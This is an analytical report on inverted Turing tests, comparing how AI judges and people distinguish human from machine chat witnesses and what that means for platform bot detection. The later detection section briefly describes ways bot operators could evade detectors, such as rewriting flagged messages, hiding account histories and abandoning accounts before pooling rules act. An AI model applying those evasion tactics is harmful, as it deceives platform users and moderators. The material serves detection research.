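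So the judge can handle new voices, unfamiliar background noise and at least one new synthesiser. But each outside set contained only humans or only machines, so the two groups still differed in how they were recorded or produced. None included a live conversation with a speech-to-speech system that was absent from the judge's training data. The researchers could test this by leaving one of the nine systems out of training and then checking whether the judge can distinguish it from people recorded in the same room.

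## Scoring different judges on equal terms

Published accuracies range from 31% for GPT-3.5 in 2024 to 89% for GPTZero in 2026, but they can't be compared directly. The tests had different proportions of machines, and some had the judge assess one witness while others let the judge compare two. Correcting for these differences greatly narrows some of the gaps. The raw accuracies and pass rates below come from the studies, and all the corrected figures are this report's own calculations.

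### How the mix of witnesses changes a score

In the 2025 experiment, GPT-4o correctly identified 92% of the human witnesses and 25% of the machines. Because 64% of the witnesses were machines, its overall accuracy was only 49%. The live interrogators correctly identified 71% of the humans and 60% of the machines, and their overall accuracy was 15 points higher than GPT-4o's.

Suppose instead that 80% of the witnesses had been human and that every judge had kept the same error rates. GPT-4o would have scored 79% and the live interrogators 69%. At those same error rates, GPT-4o would have outscored the live interrogators whenever more than 62.5% of the witnesses were human.

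Another common measure, the F1 score, has a similar problem because it depends on which kind of witness the judge is trying to identify. With machines as the target, it combines the share of machines that a judge catches with the share of the judge's "AI" verdicts that are right. Rathi and colleagues reported F1 scores on this basis of 0.69 for live interrogators, 0.63 for readers and 0.39 for GPT-4o. With humans as the target, the same verdicts give about 0.59, 0.57 and 0.56, which puts GPT-4o almost level with the readers.

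Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend a measure that avoids both problems:

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of humans judged correctly + share of machines judged correctly)

Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the number of witnesses of each kind or on which kind is the target. Collot and colleagues wanted a way to choose judges that check language model output for rule violations. In one of their examples, 8.3% of the texts were violations. One judge caught 76% of the violations and passed 85% of the harmless texts, while another caught 57% and passed 92%. The second judge had higher accuracy (90% against 85%) because nearly all the texts were harmless, but the first had higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%).

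In the 2025 experiment, balanced accuracy is 65.5% for the live interrogators, 63% for the readers and 58.5% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o is still last, but this correction narrows its gap with the interrogators from 15 points to 7. Paired tests don't need it, because every pair contains one human and one machine.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Balanced accuracy still lowers a judge's score for leaning heavily towards one answer. Suppose Ben reads transcripts and answers "human" whenever the witness seems human enough. If he becomes more trusting, he will answer "human" on a weaker impression, so he will recognise more of the humans and miss more of the machines, although his ability to tell them apart hasn't changed.

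The d-prime (d′) values given earlier for two psychiatrists come from signal detection theory, which measures sensitivity separately from the tendency to prefer one answer. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain how to apply it to any task in which people have to discriminate between two types of stimulus. The calculation starts from two pass rates. H is the share of human witnesses that the judge calls human, and F is the share of machine witnesses that the judge calls human. The formulas are:

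sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The judge leans towards "human" if c is negative and towards "AI" if c is positive.

The readers in 2025 judged 73% of the humans and 47% of the machines to be human. Since z(73%) is 0.61 and z(47%) is −0.08, their d′ is 0.69 and their c is −0.27. The table gives the results for all three judges.

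| Judge | Published accuracy | Balanced accuracy (recalculated) | d′ (recalculated) | c (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live interrogators | 64% | 65.5% | 0.81 | −0.15 |
| Transcript readers | 60% | 63% | 0.69 | −0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 58.5% | 0.73 | −1.04 |

On these figures, GPT-4o separated humans from machines about as well as the people did, but it was far more biased towards answering "human". If each judge had set the cut-off halfway between the typical human and the typical machine, GPT-4o would have scored 64%, the live interrogators 66% and the readers 63%. Most of GPT-4o's deficit therefore came from this bias, which caused many errors because machines made up a large share of the sample.

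Rathi and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o was "less sensitive to this distinction" than people. The table doesn't support that if "sensitive" has its technical meaning, though GPT-4o was the worse judge as tested. Its balanced accuracy was 7 points lower, with a 95% range of roughly 2 to 12 points if all verdicts are treated as independent.

The d′ values are too close to rank. Rounding in the published percentages alone means GPT-4o's d′ could be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.78. If GPT-4o judged about 600 conversations once each, the 95% range is roughly 0.45 to 1.0.

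The calculation also assumes that a judge's impressions of humans and of machines form two bell curves with the same spread, and that the judge uses a fixed cut-off. Getting the shape of the curves wrong matters most for a judge like GPT-4o, whose cut-off is far to one side. All three kinds of judge in this experiment also rated their confidence, so researchers could check the assumption about the curves by trying many cut-offs instead of one.

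One model is more likely to apply a fixed cut-off than 50 readers are. Suppose two readers each have a d′ of 1, but one is very trusting (c = −1) and the other very suspicious (c = 1). Pooling their verdicts before calculating d′ gives only 0.62. The human figures in the table come from pooled verdicts, so they probably understate what a typical person can do.

### The effect of including ELIZA

The "machines" in the table range from ELIZA to GPT-4o with its best persona prompt. The published pass rates allow a separate calculation for each of these two, with the same human witnesses as the comparison.

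| Machine witness | Readers' d′ (recalculated) | GPT-4o's d′ (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 1.79 | 2.40 |
| GPT-4o with the best persona | −0.38 | −0.24 |
| All machines together | 0.69 | 0.73 |

Both judges easily separated ELIZA from people, but both also found the best persona more human than real humans, so the combined figure of about 0.7 describes neither result.

Including ELIZA also affects the comparison between the judges. GPT-4o caught 84% of the ELIZA witnesses but only 25% of all the machines, so a large share of the machines it caught must have been ELIZA. The published paper doesn't say how many of the 395 machine games involved ELIZA. If a fifth did, two thirds of the machines GPT-4o caught were ELIZA, and leaving ELIZA out would reduce d′ to about 0.14 for GPT-4o and 0.47 for the readers. If a tenth did, the values would be 0.51 and 0.59.

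Either way, GPT-4o scores lower than the readers. It was probably less sensitive than people to the difference between humans and modern language models, as well as biased, and the pooled d′ hid this because GPT-4o was good at identifying ELIZA. Jones and Bergen have released the full transcripts of the live games, so anyone can count the ELIZA games and replace these estimates with exact figures.

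### What a score below chance means

Bias alone can push raw accuracy below 50%, as it did for GPT-4o in 2025, but not balanced accuracy. A judge who always says "human" still has a balanced accuracy of 50%. A balanced accuracy clearly below 50% means that the judge has noticed a real difference between humans and machines and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

GPT-4 scored below chance in 2024, with an accuracy of 36.4%. Reversing all its verdicts would have raised that to 63.6%. Half of the transcripts had a human witness, so its balanced accuracy was also 36.4%. Its d′ was −0.70, with almost no bias toward either verdict. GPT-4o's d′ a year later was about as large, but positive.

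Collot and colleagues note that flipping a judge's answers can correct this kind of systematic mistake. But a tester needs transcripts with known answers to find out that the judge is usually wrong, and the correction may fail when the machines change. For example, the live interrogators in the paired test picked the human in only 40% of the benchmark pairs in which the machine had a persona, so flipping their answers would have raised their accuracy to 60%. When the machine had no persona, flipping them would have cut their accuracy from 69% to 31%.

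### Comparing single verdicts with pairs

Signal detection theory also predicts how much a judge gains from seeing witnesses in pairs. With one witness, Ben has to compare his impression with a cut-off. The best cut-off is halfway between the average human and the average machine, which is d′/2 from each. With two witnesses he needs no cut-off, because he can simply choose the one who seems more human. His impression of the human exceeds his impression of the machine by d′ on average. That difference varies more than either impression alone, with a standard deviation of √2 instead of 1. So:

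best accuracy on single witnesses = Φ(d′/2)

accuracy on pairs = Φ(d′/√2)

Φ reverses z, turning a position on the bell curve back into a percentage. The score on pairs is higher because d′ is divided by √2 (about 1.41) instead of 2. A judge with a d′ of 1 would get 69% on single witnesses and 76% on pairs.

Hager and colleagues tested GPTZero on single dialogues and on pairs, so its results can be used to check the formulas. It classified 77.4% of the single dialogues correctly. If it had no bias, z(77.4%) = 0.75 is half its d′, so d′ is 1.50. Dividing 1.50 by √2 gives 1.06, which corresponds to 86% correct on pairs, compared with GPTZero's actual score of 89.4%.

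The extra three or four points are near the limit of what chance could produce. They could also come from bias in GPTZero's single verdicts, which the conversion assumed were unbiased. For example, if GPTZero was right about 93% of one kind of witness and 62% of the other, its average would be 77.4% and its expected score on pairs 89.4%. The final step in its program, which changes uncertain verdicts to "human", could cause such an imbalance. The two witnesses in a pair also faced the same interrogator, so any effect of the interrogator's style on both scores would cancel out in the comparison.

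The next table puts some results from both kinds of test on one scale. The last column shows how often each judge would be right if it judged witnesses one at a time with an unbiased cut-off.

| Judge | Test | Published accuracy | d′ (recalculated) | Single-witness equivalent (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live interrogators | Single, 2025 | 64% | 0.81 | 66% |
| GPT-4o | Single, 2025 | 49% | 0.73 | 64% |
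| Live interrogators | Paired, 2026 | 54.6% | 0.16 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Paired, 2026 | 77.9% | 1.09 | 71% |
| GPTZero | Paired, 2026 | 89.4% | 1.77 | 81% |

Opus leads GPT-4o by 29 points in the published scores but by only 7 on the common scale. Most of the apparent progress between the two experiments therefore came from GPT-4o's bias and the switch to pairs.

This comparison is unfair to Opus because the machines it judged were harder to tell from people. Live interrogators had a d′ of 0.81 in the 2025 test but 0.16 on the benchmark pairs. Progress is better measured by comparing each model with the people who held the conversations it judged. GPT-4o's d′ was 0.08 below theirs, and Opus's was 0.93 above. Part of Opus's lead may come from the benchmark interrogators having to question two witnesses at once. But even if they had matched the 0.81 of the 2025 interrogators, Opus would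 still have been ahead.

The paired figures also average over machines that are easy to identify and machines that are hard to identify. Opus has a d′ of 2.44 on pairs without a persona and 0.32 on pairs with one, equivalent to 89% and 56% accuracy on single witnesses. A platform judging one disguised account at a time could therefore expect Opus to do only slightly better than guessing, even with a well-chosen cut-off.

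Some results are equivalent to scores on pairs even though the test wasn't paired. On news articles, DetectGPT scored a randomly chosen machine-written article higher than a randomly chosen human-written one 95% of the time. This is equivalent to picking the machine's article from a pair 95% of the time, and corresponds to about 88% accuracy on single articles. Similarly, the 91% for trait ratings of cancer patients corresponds to about 83% on single patients. Both figures need this conversion before they can be compared with accuracy on single verdicts.

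### A checklist for comparing judges

No formula can make up for judges having seen different conversations, or for missing details about their errors. A study that compares judges should do the following:

- Give every judge the same transcripts. Researchers can then look directly at the transcripts on which one judge was right and another wrong, and a difficult batch can't put one judge at a disadvantage.
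- Recruit live interrogators and transcript readers from the same population, as the 2025 experiment did.
- Publish the errors separately for humans and for each machine and prompt, with the number of verdicts in each group. Small groups may contain no errors at all, as when Opus picked the human in all 61 ELIZA pairs. The formula would then give an infinite d′. A standard remedy, which the neuroscience study *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* used for people who made no false alarms, is a small adjustment to the counts.
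- Include ELIZA, but report it separately. Jones and Bergen decided in advance that GPT-4 would pass only if interrogators failed to beat chance against it and did beat chance against ELIZA. The second condition guards against mistaking an insensitive experiment for a convincing machine. For a statistical detector, a failure on ELIZA may instead mean that the program recognises only language models, as with GPTZero.
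- Calculate the uncertainty from both the number of transcripts and the number of judges. Several verdicts by one reader, or on one conversation, are not independent pieces of evidence. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) provides free software that calculates these measures for each person. It also recommends multilevel models, which can allow for differences between people. Running one language model many times does not increase the number of judges, so a claim about language models in general requires several different models.

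## Checking whether a model judges humanness as people do

Stuart Watt designed the inverted test to check whether a machine judges humanness as people do, mistakes included, so a judge that caught every bot would fail it. By this standard GPT-4o, which was 49% accurate in 2025, arguably came closer to passing than the much more accurate judges of 2026.

### Watt's argument from naive psychology

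Watt started from what he called naive psychology, which *The Naive Psychology Manifesto* describes as our ability to see one another "as minds rather than as bodies". People use it from childhood to predict and explain what others do, and they apply it very freely. Watt cites an experiment in which people tended to attribute mental states more readily to animals that more closely resembled humans.

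A Turing test depends on this faculty. When Ana decides that her witness is a person, she relies partly on what the witness typed and partly on what she expects a mind to be like. Watt thought this made the test unreliable, since an observer can see a mind where there is none or overlook one that is there. He also suggested that intelligence might be a joint property of the system and its observer.

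He therefore proposed studying the observer's side of the test by having a machine act as the observer. Under the criterion in his 1996 article, which Rathi and colleagues quote, the machine passes if it makes the same correct and mistaken judgements as people. It should be unable to tell two people apart, or to tell a person from a machine that can pass an ordinary Turing test, but it should recognise any machine that human observers recognise. For example, if people recognise ELIZA as a machine but mistake GPT-4.5 with a persona for a human, the judge must do the same.

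In his thesis, Watt worded part of the criterion differently, so that the judge must fail to tell a human from "a machine of the same class as itself". This can contradict the rest of the criterion. People easily recognise GPT-4o as a machine when it has minimal instructions, so a GPT-4o judge should too, but the thesis wording requires it to fail because both are in the same class. The article's version avoids the problem because it refers only to what people can do.

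Watt saw a danger in a judge that is too similar to the witness. He compared it to a Turing test in which the observer and the human witness are identical twins, and the observer asks, "What colour are your eyes?" The observer would be using private knowledge instead of judging a mind. Watt wanted testers to choose participants who had no such advantage. GPT-4 and GPT-4o gained little from this similarity when they judged witnesses built on their own models.

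### The replies in *Psycoloquy*

Watt's article appeared in the journal *Psycoloquy*, which published four replies in 1996 and 1997. The cognitive scientist Robert French, who wrote one of the replies, summarises them in *The Turing Test* (2000), a review of the test's first 50 years.

His reply described a simple program that could pass the inverted test without having a mind. The program relies on what he calls subcognitive questions, which people answer from associations they have built up over a lifetime, mostly without noticing. For example, people might be asked how plausible "Flugblogs" is as the name of a computer company, or of air-filled bags that you tie to your feet to cross a swamp. Another question asks how good a banana split would be as medicine.

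The procedure has three steps:

1. Put a long list of these questions to a large sample of people and record their typical answers.
2. Put the same questions to both witnesses.
3. Pick as human the witness whose answers are closer to the typical ones.

The program only has to compare numbers. It would easily recognise ELIZA, but two humans would be hard to tell apart because both would give fairly typical answers.

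The difficult case is a machine that people can't identify. French's program should also mistake it for a person, and will if the human interrogators asked subcognitive questions themselves. But real interrogators mostly make small talk. If a machine handles small talk well but gives strange ratings to banana splits, the program will identify it and people won't, so the program fails Watt's test. A programmer could weaken the program until it missed the same machines as people, but would need a set of human verdicts to know which machines those were.

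French's objection still weakens Watt's case somewhat. Watt had argued that a program can easily fake an inability to discriminate, but that a human-like ability is much harder to fake. He had also dismissed a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which looks up its replies in a table of every possible conversation, because it would be impossibly large. But French's program needs only a questionnaire and a record of the answers. If something that simple could be adjusted to match human verdicts, a pass would not show that a machine understands minds.

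French also assumed that a machine without a human life could not give human answers to his questions. In 2001, Peter Turney claimed that a program could find human-like answers by checking which words occur together in 350 million web pages. French and Labiouse replied in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* that the program failed even on simple questions. Modern language models are far more capable than Turney's program. But Jones and Bergen let their interrogators choose what to ask, so their experiments don't show whether a systematic list of questions like French's would still expose a machine.

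The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected that the inverted test is "provably redundant". French agrees in his review that a standard Turing test can simulate it. Ana could, for example, paste two old conversations into the chat and ask her witness which one involved a machine. If the witness judged them as no person would, that could reveal it to be a machine. A sufficiently thorough standard test could therefore reveal anything an inverted test reveals.

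In his thesis, Watt concedes that Bringsjord's objection is probably right in principle, provided that the interrogator is critical enough and has no time limit. In practice, he argues, people attribute minds too readily to be that critical. The later live tests support him, since interrogators had five minutes and few asked demanding questions. Researchers can also use an inverted test to collect hundreds of verdicts and compare each one with a human verdict on the same transcript. The objection shows that the inverted test adds no power in principle, but it doesn't make the test less useful for measurement.

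Kenneth Ford and Patrick Hayes wanted researchers to abandon both versions. They had earlier asked why anyone would build a machine that could pass Turing's test when human cognition is not in short supply. A similar question applies to building a model that judges humanness as people do, because a judge with human blind spots makes a poor bot detector. But testers could use such a model to predict which bots would fool the public, instead of recruiting new readers every time.

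The sociologist Harry Collins proposed a different test, the Editing Test, based on how skilfully people correct faults in speech, writing and handwriting as they interpret them. Watt had borrowed a related idea from him. In a standard Turing test, the human repairs the machine's mistakes, but nobody checks whether the machine can do the same for the human. The Editing Test measures this skill directly, but it doesn't ask the machine to decide who has a mind.

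### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Watt's criterion requires a judge to be right and wrong about the same witnesses as people are, which similar accuracy doesn't establish. On Inverse Turing Bench, Hager and colleagues report 55.1% accuracy for GPT-5.4 mini at high reasoning effort and 54.6% for the live interrogators. With these scores, the model and the interrogators could have chosen the same witness in almost every pair or in only about 10% of them.

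Counting how often two judges agree is better, but it can mislead when both prefer the same answer. Two judges who each say "human" at random 90% of the time will still agree on 82% of witnesses.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judges would agree if each kept the same proportion of "human" verdicts but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means they always agree, 0 means they agree as often as they would by chance, and a negative value means they agree less often than that.

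Suppose that Ben and a language model judge the same 100 transcripts, with these invented results:

| | Model: human | Model: AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben: human | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Ben: AI | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Ben and the model agree on 50 + 20 = 70 transcripts, so observed agreement is 0.70. By chance, both would label a transcript "human" with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and "AI" with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Chance agreement is therefore 0.54, and κ = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.35, which means their agreement is only about a third of the way from chance to complete agreement.

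### How far models and people agree

In the 2025 experiment, readers agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.54 and with the live interrogators at 0.43. GPT-4o agreed with people at a kappa between 0.20 and 0.27.

The readers' 0.54 is a sensible standard for a model, which can hardly be expected to agree with people more than they agree with each other. GPT-4o reached half of it at most. Some of this shortfall comes from how often it answered "human". It did so for 81% of witnesses, while the published pass rates imply about 56% for readers and 51% for live interrogators. That difference limited GPT-4o's kappa to about 0.46 with readers and 0.39 with interrogators, even if it had ranked the witnesses from least to most human exactly as they did. The highest possible kappa between readers and interrogators was about 0.90. GPT-4o's impressions of the witnesses may therefore have been closer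 to people's than its kappa suggests, but with a much lower threshold for calling a witness human.

The agreement is also higher than the judges' accuracy alone would produce. If their errors had been independent, all these kappas would have been below 0.1. Something about particular witnesses led GPT-4o and people to the same verdicts. Both usually recognised ELIZA as a machine and usually judged the best persona human, as Watt's criterion requires. But GPT-4o called 75% of the machines human, compared with 47% for readers. Calculating kappa separately for each machine would show whether the agreement extends to individual conversations or only reflects which machines are convincing.

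Rathi and colleagues (2024) report the share of identical verdicts without correcting for chance. GPT-4 gave its two answers almost equally often, so chance agreement with any other judge was about 50%. The kappas below are estimated from the published pass rates.

| Judges compared in 2024 | Same verdict | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 69% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 and readers | 56% | 0.1 |
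| Readers and live interrogators | 55% | 0.1 |
| GPT-4 and live interrogators | 44% | −0.1 |

The two models agreed with each other far more than either did with people. GPT-4's kappa with the interrogators was negative, as one would expect from a judge that mistook humans for machines and machines for humans. Given their accuracies, GPT-4 and the interrogators would have agreed on about 46% of verdicts even if their errors had otherwise been unrelated.

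Rathi and colleagues took the 56% as a sign that any model of mind GPT-4 has differs systematically from people's. That is hard to defend, because the readers agreed with the live interrogators no more than with GPT-4. By the same reasoning, the two groups of people would also have systematically different models of mind. The groups did come from different populations, which may be one reason human agreement was so much higher in 2025.

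The 2024 paper describes GPT-4 and the human readers as equally accurate, although GPT-4 scored 36.4% and the readers scored 48.6%. It reports a test statistic of z = 1.75 with p = 0.81, but a z of 1.75 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08. There may be a real difference in accuracy, so the experiment is weak evidence both that the models matched people's ability and that the models had a different idea of what a mind is.

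### Similar reasons for different verdicts

In both experiments, people and models gave much the same reasons for their verdicts. In 2024, the most common reason for an "AI" verdict was unnatural responses from the witness. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 put more weight than readers did on social and emotional qualities, such as a lack of personality. For "human" verdicts, all three kinds of judge most often mentioned plausible responses and an informal tone. In 2025, all judges again commonly cited tone, informality and unnatural replies, but GPT-4o relied more than people did on grammar and politeness.

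These reasons can hide considerable disagreement. Ben might read "cold pizza lol dont judge" and call the witness human because of its informal tone. A model might find the slang forced and call the same witness an AI, giving "unnatural reply" as its reason. Another judge might use "unnatural" for replies that are too polite. A category like this records that something about the style seemed wrong, but not what it was or how much of it the judge would tolerate.

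The comparison also adds up reasons over many transcripts, so Ben's totals could match the model's even if the two disagreed about every witness. For example, each could cite informality in half of their "human" verdicts, but for entirely different witnesses.

The method may have made the reasons look more alike than they were. Rathi and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the 2024 explanations into existing categories, based on the transcript and verdict as well as the explanation. Fixed categories remove differences in wording, and with the whole transcript available, GPT-4o could have partly filled in vague explanations with its own interpretation. Having people sort a sample from the explanations alone would show how much this matters.

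### Why stated reasons may not be the real ones

The 2024 models were instructed to give a verdict, then a confidence rating, then up to 300 characters of reasoning. A language model writes from left to right, so a model that followed this order gave its verdict of "human" or "AI" before it wrote its explanation. The explanation may still mention what influenced the verdict, but the model can't have used it to reach that verdict.

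When questioned about its strategy after judging 50 transcripts in one session, GPT-4 gave a more elaborate account. According to this account, it had moved on from grammar to subtler signs such as humour, emotional nuance and cultural references. Human readers also described a change. Many first checked for formality and good grammar, and later became suspicious of misplaced slang and excessive informality. GPT-4's account sounds as reasonable as theirs, but a language model can produce a reasonable account of how to detect an AI without having followed it.

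People don't have full access to their own reasoning either. French's review gives an example from the AI researcher Donald Michie. English speakers can correctly pronounce the plurals of the invented words "platch", "snorp" and "brell", but most couldn't explain the rule they follow. Similarly, Ben may react to a pattern in the timing of the witness's jokes but report only that the replies felt unnatural.

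An experiment can find what actually influences verdicts by changing one feature at a time. A tester could correct the witness's spelling in a transcript, then give the original and corrected versions to different readers and to separate instances of a model. If the model's verdicts change and the readers' don't, spelling matters more to the model, even if their stated reasons suggest otherwise. Rathi and colleagues suggest this kind of study, along with an interactive inverted test, to find out what makes people but not models perceive a human-like mind.

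### When a judge beats people

GPTZero has the highest accuracy on Inverse Turing Bench, though it is not designed to represent what a witness thinks or feels. This leads Hager and colleagues to ask whether the inverted test is a valid test of theory of mind, the ability to work out other people's mental states. Their doubt is justified if the test is scored by accuracy, because a classifier can score highly by using patterns in the wording. A high score is therefore no evidence that a judge has a human-like understanding of minds.

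GPTZero would not pass Watt's test, because its errors differ from people's. It was close to chance with ELIZA, which live interrogators usually recognised, and it was right about most of the persona witnesses that fooled them. French's objection requires a mindless judge that makes the same errors as people. Training a classifier on the interrogators' verdicts instead of the correct answers might produce one. If the classifier then made the same mistakes as people on new conversations, it would meet Watt's criterion even though it had only learned to copy human judgements.

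Claude Opus 4.6 meets half of the criterion because it recognises ELIZA and the other machines that people can identify. It fails the other half because it judged 59% of the persona pairs correctly, compared with 40% for the interrogators. According to Hager and colleagues, Watt thought that a judge more accurate than people might have a different kind of intelligence, one better at telling humans from machines. If Opus instead did better because it saw the witness models' output in training, that advantage would be close to the private knowledge in Watt's example of the twins.

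Either way, Opus does not judge those pairs as people do, though it got 41% of them wrong. Comparing its mistakes with the interrogators' could show whether the same witnesses fooled both. If so, Opus may rely on many of the same cues as people, plus some knowledge of how language models write. If its mistakes were unrelated to theirs, it is probably using entirely different evidence.

Even if people and models agreed perfectly on which witnesses were human, part of Watt's question would remain unanswered, because judging whether a witness is human isn't quite the same as judging whether it has a mind. A judge can recognise a chatbot's style without forming any opinion about its thoughts, and a person can know they are talking to a chatbot and still feel that it understands them. A more direct test would be to ask people and models what a witness believed, wanted or felt at some point in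 the conversation and compare their answers.

Watt considered adapting the false-belief tests that psychologists use with children, in which the child has to work out that a puppet is mistaken about something. He worried that replacing the visible puppet with a written description might change the result. But he also pointed out that Jane Austen's readers have no trouble following what her characters think of one another, so text can provide the necessary evidence.

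## Detecting machine interlocutors at scale

If one speaker in twenty on a platform were a machine, the most accurate detector on Inverse Turing Bench would flag more than five people for every machine it caught. Platforms can reduce these errors by pooling evidence about an account. They can also require machines to identify themselves or people to prove they are human, instead of relying on style.

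### What changes outside the laboratory

Two strangers in a comment thread may both be people or both be bots, so a platform has to judge each speaker separately. On the benchmark, GPTZero's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 77.4% when the only change was judging each speaker separately.

Forum conversations also contain less evidence, because most users have no reason to test one another. The platform doesn't know which models or personas to look for.

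Bot operators can adapt to detection. GPTZero is a commercial product, so they could check each message with it and rewrite the ones it flags. Hager and colleagues did not publish their detailed analysis of the judges' errors, partly because a list of exploitable cues could encourage people to tune systems to the benchmark. They also warn that someone could use the transcripts to train models that are harder to detect. Operators can also hide evidence without changing their text. According to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality*, Reddit moderators reported that bot farms were using a privacy setting to conceal their accounts' posting histories.

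### How the base rate limits a detector

The base rate is the share of machines among all the speakers a platform checks. Suppose it checks one speaker in each of a million conversations, and 50,000 of these speakers (5%) are machines. A judge that identifies both machines and people correctly 77.4% of the time will flag 38,700 of the machines. It will also flag about 215,000 of the 950,000 people, so only about 15% of its flags will be correct.

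In general, if b is the base rate, D the share of machines the judge flags and F the share of people it flags:

share of flags that are correct = bD / [bD + (1 − b)F]

The table applies this to the same judge at four base rates.

| Base rate | Machines flagged | People flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7,700 | 223,700 | 3% |
| 5% | 38,700 | 214,700 | 15% |
| 20% | 154,800 | 180,800 | 46% |
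| 50% | 387,000 | 113,000 | 77% |

The share of correct flags matches the judge's laboratory accuracy only in the last row, because laboratory tests like the benchmark use equal numbers of humans and machines. The 5% base rate is only an illustration. A platform can't estimate its own base rate by counting flags, because this judge would flag 25% of conversations at a base rate of 5% and almost 23% if there were no machines.

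GPTZero may not have been equally accurate with humans and machines. If it correctly identified 93% of the humans and 62% of the machines, 32% of its flags would be correct in the 5% example. If those two rates were reversed, only 11% would be. A platform therefore needs to know how often the detector mistakes people for machines, which overall accuracy doesn't show.

For 90% of flags to be correct while the judge still catches 77.4% of the machines, it could wrongly flag only 4,300 people, a false alarm rate of about 0.45%, or one-fiftieth of 22.6%. The platform could reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence for each flag, but it would miss more machines. In the bell-curve model used earlier, GPTZero's single verdicts correspond to a d′ of 1.50. At that d′, a cut-off strict enough to make 90% of flags correct would catch fewer than 1% of the machines. At the d′ of 1.77 from its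 paired score, such a cut-off would catch between 4% and 5%. These estimates depend on the extreme tails of the curves, where the model is least reliable, but they show that a stricter cut-off isn't enough. Catching 77.4% of machines with a false alarm rate of 0.45% would require a d′ of about 3.4.

In its developers' own tests on other kinds of text, GPTZero caught 97% of machines and flagged only 1% of people. Even if it did about as well on chat, about one flag in six would be wrong with machines making up 5% of interlocutors. In 2024, Rathi and colleagues considered their own best detector, which was 69% accurate, impractical for real use because false positives could harm people.

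### Pooling several conversations from one account

An account usually takes part in more than one conversation, so a platform can wait for several verdicts before acting. The next table uses the same 77.4% judge, assuming that 5% of accounts are machines and that the judge's errors are independent. Independence here means that a mistake about one conversation doesn't make a mistake about the account's next one more likely.

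| Rule for flagging an account | Machine accounts flagged | Human accounts flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation, flagged | 77% | 22.6% | 15% |
| At least 3 of 5 flagged | 92% | 8.0% | 38% |
| At least 4 of 5 flagged | 68% | 1.1% | 77% |
| All 5 flagged | 28% | 0.06% | 96% |
| At least 7 of 10 flagged | 83% | 0.19% | 96% |

If the platform judged each account on ten conversations instead of one, it could catch more machines and still be right about almost every account it flagged. But a bot could have ten conversations before the platform acted, and an operator who knew the rule could abandon each account after nine.

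In practice, the errors won't be independent. A bot with a fixed persona writes much the same way every time, so a judge that takes its slang for a teenager's in one conversation will probably do so in the next nine. Judges also repeatedly mistake people with an unusual style for bots. Suppose that 2% of people write in a way that makes the judge flag 90% of their conversations, while its average error rate on people stays at 22.6%. Under the seven-out-of-ten rule, the platform would flag almost all of these people. The share of correct flags would fall from 96% to about 68%, and more than nine in ten of the wrongly flagged accounts would belong to this small group. Collecting more conversations would not help them, since the judge would keep making the same mistake.

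To estimate the real gain, researchers would need to collect several conversations from each of many people and bots and score the results by account. The published benchmark results are for individual games and pairs, so they can't provide this estimate.

A fixed persona can also expose a bot when several accounts share it. Ten accounts with the same jokes and favourite taco place may each seem human, but a platform that compares them could notice the resemblance. To avoid this, an operator would have to give every account a different, equally convincing persona.

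### Layered and combined judges

Running a large language model on every conversation costs more than running a small classifier, and human reviewers cost more still. A platform might therefore run the classifier first, send whatever it flags to the language model, and have people review the rest.

The table shows what happens to the million conversations in such a system. The calculation uses GPTZero's accuracy of 77.4% and, for Claude Opus 4.6, the 71% accuracy on single witnesses estimated earlier from its paired score. The human reviewers have the same error rates as the students who read transcripts in 2025, who correctly identified 73% of humans and 53% of machines. All errors are assumed to be independent.

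| Judge | Conversations judged | Machines still flagged | People still flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 1,000,000 | 38,700 | 214,700 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 253,000 | 27,500 | 62,300 | 31% |
| Human readers | 90,000 | 14,600 | 16,800 | 46% |

After three rounds, the system would still flag more people than machines and would have missed 71% of the machines. At one minute per transcript, the human review would take 1,500 hours. Professional moderators might do better than students, especially if they could see an account's history, but human review of transcripts alone adds little. The assumption that judgments are independent is also optimistic, because someone whose writing looked artificial to one judge may well look artificial to the next.

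The cheap detector saves money by cutting the number of conversations Opus has to read by about three quarters. The platform could save more by turning off Opus's reasoning, which added only about 0.4 points to its benchmark score. But Opus would never see the machines that the cheap detector missed. These would include many simple scripted bots like ELIZA, which Opus recognised every time and GPTZero often missed. To catch them, the platform would also have to pay for Opus to read some of the other 747,000 conversations.

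Alternatively, the platform could give both judges every conversation and combine their scores. GPTZero's trouble with ELIZA and Opus's with personas suggest that the combination could beat either judge alone, but Hager and colleagues leave that experiment to future work. If the two judges' errors were independent, the best weighted combination would have:

d′ = √(1.50² + 1.09²) ≈ 1.85

That corresponds to about 82% accuracy on single witnesses, compared with 77.4% for GPTZero alone. If 5% of witnesses were machines, about 20% of the flags would be correct. A combination trained to vary each judge's weight from case to case might do better than this simple weighting.

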